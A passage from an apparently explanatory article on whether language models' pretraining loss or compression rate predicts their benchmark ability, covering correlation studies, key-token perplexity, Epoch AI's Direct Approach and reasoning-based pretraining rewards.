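| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 |
| Programming | Python code | 3 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 |

Falcon-7B, for example, needed 0.649 bits per character for web pages and averaged 47.9% on the knowledge benchmarks. Llama-2-70B needed 0.527 bits and averaged 63.1%. Across all three areas, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

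The correlation depends on the kind of text used to measure loss. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared maths scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. They left the Qwen models out of the maths fit because a test for memorisation suggested these models had trained on questions from two of the benchmarks.

Newer models showed a similar pattern in a 2026 check. Tan and colleagues gave the 80 models from their July 2026 test the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU, without worked examples, and counted the letter from A to D with the highest probability as each model's answer. Models that compressed scientific papers and code better tended to have higher accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of −0.884 (95% interval −0.942 to −0.783). A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models, and −1 would mean that the better compressor always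 had the higher accuracy.

The correlation was almost as strong, at −0.871, for all 14 categories of text together. Loss on technical text therefore predicts MMLU accuracy only slightly better than loss on text in general, which suggests that the correlation mostly reflects the models' overall quality.

### Why equal gains in loss may not bring equal gains in ability

A correlation based on order says nothing about the size of the gains. These four invented models have a Spearman correlation of exactly −1:

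| Model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30% |
| B | 0.9 | 60% |
| C | 0.8 | 68% |
| D | 0.7 | 70% |

Lowering the loss by 0.1 adds 30 percentage points between A and B but only 2 between C and D.

The straight line that Huang and colleagues fitted describes the size of the gains, but it covers models of very different sizes. Among the six models in their tables with 50 billion to 72 billion parameters, the correlation between knowledge score and bits per character is only −0.31. Llama-2-70B predicts web pages clearly better than Mixtral-8x7B (0.527 against 0.559 bits per character), but their knowledge scores are nearly the same (63.1% and 63.2%).

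Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and a narrow range weakens a correlation. The six scores differ by at most 2.2 points, about as much as rewording the prompts can change a score. But the strong correlation across all sizes doesn't guarantee that, of two large models, the one that predicts text better is also more capable.

Larger models also have lower losses and higher scores, so any ability that improves with size will correlate with loss, even if better prediction of ordinary text doesn't contribute to it. In the July 2026 test, size alone explained 91.5% of the variation in compression rate. Comparing models of the same size that were trained differently would better test whether lower loss itself contributes to ability.

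The format of a benchmark can matter more than the loss. Falcon-7B and Yi-6B compress web pages almost equally well, at 0.649 and 0.638 bits per character. Huang and colleagues tested them on MMLU in two ways:

| Format | Falcon-7B | Yi-6B |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees only the question, and the likeliest answer counts as its choice | 41.9% | 45.8% |
| The model sees all four options and chooses a letter | 27.7% | 64.0% |

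Random guessing would score 25%. Falcon-7B had apparently learned many answers that it could not match to a letter. Huang and colleagues suspect that models such as Yi-6B were trained on multiple-choice questions, which would raise their scores without improving their predictions of ordinary text.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. They report that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed, and that this method extrapolates better than predicting the loss first. If −ln(accuracy) halved with each step up in budget, for example, a model that started at 30% would reach 55%, then 74%, then 86%. The gains shrink, but accuracy can approach 100% because each question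 has a right answer, whereas the loss on ordinary text approaches a floor above zero.

### How an average can hide a large improvement

In a worked solution to a maths problem, a few tokens decide whether the answer is right. Many of the others are easy for any model, or depend on wording that no model can predict, so better reasoning affects neither. Suppose that 5% of the tokens are decisive, that the model's loss on them halves, and that nothing else changes:

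| | Share of tokens | Loss before, nats | Loss after, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive tokens | 5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Other tokens | 95% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average | 100% | 1.910 | 1.905 |

The average falls by only 0.3%. But if a solution needs 20 decisive tokens, all correct, the chance of success rises from e^(−4), or 1.8%, to e^(−2), or 13.5%. (The jumps that appear under exact match arise in the same way.)

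At four bytes per token, a fall of 0.005 nats per token in average loss is about 0.002 bits per byte. The size formula's typical error in the July 2026 test was more than ten times larger, so a comparison between models would not reveal the improvement. Slightly better prediction of spelling or stock phrases could lower the average by the same amount with no effect on maths.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, found something similar for tasks that require information from far back in a text. To find the tokens that matter for such tasks, they had a strong model predict each token twice, with the full context and with only the last K tokens, and calculated the difference:

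ln P(token | full context) − ln P(token | last K tokens)

They call a token a key token if this difference exceeds 2 and its probability with the full context is above e^(−2), or 13.5%. The first condition means that the distant text must make the token at least 7.4 times as likely. The second excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the full context. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2. Arbuzov and colleagues take the 9% in their argument about long outputs from this result.

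Fang and colleagues then measured the perplexity of nine models on 50 of these reports, with up to 32,000 tokens of context, and compared it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. A useful measure should have a strong negative correlation with the scores.

| Benchmark | Perplexity on all tokens | Perplexity on key tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.24 | −0.90 |
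| RULER | 0.27 | −0.90 |

Ordinary perplexity was practically useless for ranking these nine models, though most were of similar size, which makes a strong correlation less likely. Fang and colleagues got more direct evidence by training Llama-2-7B further on long books, once in the usual way and once giving up to five times as much weight to tokens that benefited from distant text. After 200 steps, accuracy at retrieving a number from a specified line of a long text was 24% with ordinary training and 46% with the extra weight. When they trained on scientific papers instead, the scores were 14% and 16%, so the benefit varies a great deal.

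Key tokens depend on distant text, but they don't necessarily require reasoning. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested key-token perplexity on different styles of written reasoning with Gemma-3 4B. Two versions of the measure had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The paper suggests that the reasoning texts were too short to benefit from a correction for long contexts. This fits with *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), which reports that ordinary perplexity predicts performance well on short tasks but much less well for long contexts.

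Distant text also helps predict tokens other than key tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting. Both findings can be true, since distant text may improve predictions slightly for many tokens and greatly for a few.

The measure is unstable when it averages over few tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which uses it to compare model designs, leaves out texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because their estimates sometimes become extremely large.

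### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to derive capability from loss without using benchmarks. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, uses the loss to estimate how much text an expert judge would have to read to tell whether a model or a person wrote it. They argue that if the judge cannot tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model must be about as good as a human scientist at writing such papers.

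The calculation starts with an ideal judge, who knows the probabilities of both the human writers and the model. The judge begins undecided and updates the odds after each token. For human text, each token adds on average as many nats of evidence as the KL divergence between the human and the model distribution, which is the reducible loss. The judge stops on becoming confident enough, for example 90% sure. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge needs more text than the ideal one by a constant factor, the slowdown. If the judge requires the same confidence γ for either verdict, their formula simplifies to

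k ≈ s × (2γ − 1) × ln[γ / (1 − γ)] / reducible loss

where k is the expected number of tokens and s is the slowdown. At 90% confidence, (2γ − 1) × ln[γ / (1 − γ)] is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats.

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token with the original constants. At that loss, an ideal judge would need about 7 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 350, which is a few paragraphs. For the human judge to need 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.009 nats. With the same constants, this would take about two billion times Chinchilla's compute, because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the number of tokens needed by only about 1.4.

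Barnett and Besiroglu intend such figures as upper bounds, because a model may become competent at a task long before it becomes indistinguishable from a person. A model can be excellent at the board game Go, for example, without playing like a person. They also treat the two main inputs as very uncertain, with 15th to 85th percentile ranges of about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens for the length at which AI would transform the economy. Their first forecast gave noticeable probability to amounts of computing power that developers had already used without producing such an AI, so they had to adjust it.

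*Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists among the method's assumptions that performance will keep improving as current scaling laws predict. A reader's comment on *a proposed method for forecasting ai*, a blog post about the method, raises several objections:

- People predict tokens worse than language models do, so the loss of a model cannot indicate human-level reasoning. This objection misses the point, because the method compares the texts that people and models write, not how well they predict.
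- Loss on random web pages may differ from loss on scientific papers, and so may the scaling laws. This is correct, and the July 2026 test found quite different curves for different types of text.
- An important new paper goes beyond all earlier ones, so a model that imitates existing papers might only restate known ideas. The formula cannot answer this objection, because it measures similarity to the texts used for the test.

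Another problem is that the method divides by the reducible loss, which depends on the uncertain floor. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' range of floors gives a reducible loss between 0 and 0.074 nats per byte. An ideal judge would need about 24 bytes of text at the lowest floor and about 100 at the working floor, while no amount would be enough at the highest.

The reducible loss also applies only when the judge reads human text. For text that the model wrote, the calculation needs the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which loss does not measure. For the overconfident predictor in the "tea" example, the divergence is 1.84 bits for human text and 0.86 bits for the model's own text, so recognising the model's text would take about twice as long.

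The assumption that the slowdown is constant is also doubtful. Suppose a model's only weakness is a loss of 0.20 instead of 0.10 nats on the decisive 5% of tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.005 nats per token, so a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 17,600 tokens to identify it. By this calculation, the model could pass as human over a whole paper, although it completes a 20-step argument far less often. A real expert would probably notice faulty reasoning much sooner than odd spelling or word choice, so the slowdown should depend on the kind of error. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by paying readers to reveal a text word by word until they were 90% sure whether a human or a model had written it.

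### Reasoning before prediction

Standard loss measures how well a model predicts text immediately, without working anything out first. Suppose a text continues "37 × 48 =" with the right answer, 1776. The number is practically certain, but a model that has to answer immediately might give it a probability of 5%, for a loss of 4.3 bits. If the model first writes out the multiplication, the probability might rise to 90% and the loss fall to 0.15 bits.

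*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) trains a model to reason in this way about ordinary text. The model writes a chain of thought before predicting each next token, and it receives a reward only if the prediction matches the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the same idea to the next segment of a text, which is longer than a token. Neither method needs people to label the answers, because the text supplies them.

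A reward for exact matches does not encourage a model to learn the probabilities of less likely words. In the "tea" example, a model earns the most by always answering "tea", even though writers sometimes choose "coffee" or "cocoa".

*RLP* (2025) avoids this problem by rewarding a thought according to how much it raises the probability of the actual next token:

reward = ln P(next token | context, thought) − ln P(next token | context)

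A slowly updated copy of the same model computes the second probability without using a thought. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 25% to 50%, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A thought that lowers the probability makes the reward negative. Every position in a text provides such a reward, so training does not require problems with checkable answers.

Reasoning before a prediction adds no information that the context lacks, so it can lower only the reducible loss. The gain should be largest for calculations and conclusions that follow from earlier text, and there should be none where the writer chose freely between synonyms. Loss is usually measured without letting the model reason first, so it doesn't include this gain.

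### Improvements that pretraining loss does not record

A language model can become much more capable without further training if a program uses it differently. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. A search that tried several lines of reasoning and continued the promising ones raised the success rate from 4% to 74%. The model's parameters stayed the same, so its loss on any given text also stayed the same.

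Developers can also replace some pretraining with other training. If reinforcement learning replaces nine tenths of the pretraining, as in Epoch AI's rough estimate, and benchmark scores stay the same, Chinchilla's constants imply a pretraining loss of 2.04 nats instead of 1.94.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers, probably makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. Huang and colleagues exclude tuned models for this reason, arguing that they have learned the distribution of answers to requests rather than of arbitrary text. For example, a tuned model might give almost all the probability to one clear and polite wording where writers use many. This would make its answers more consistent but raise its loss on text written by people. Huang and colleagues did not measure the effect, so its size is uncertain.

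For the same reason, Tan and colleagues test only base models, and note that compression rate does not capture the instruction-following ability that models acquire after pretraining. A base model's loss may still help predict how capable the tuned model will be. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence of this for mathematical reasoning, but only from LLaMA models.
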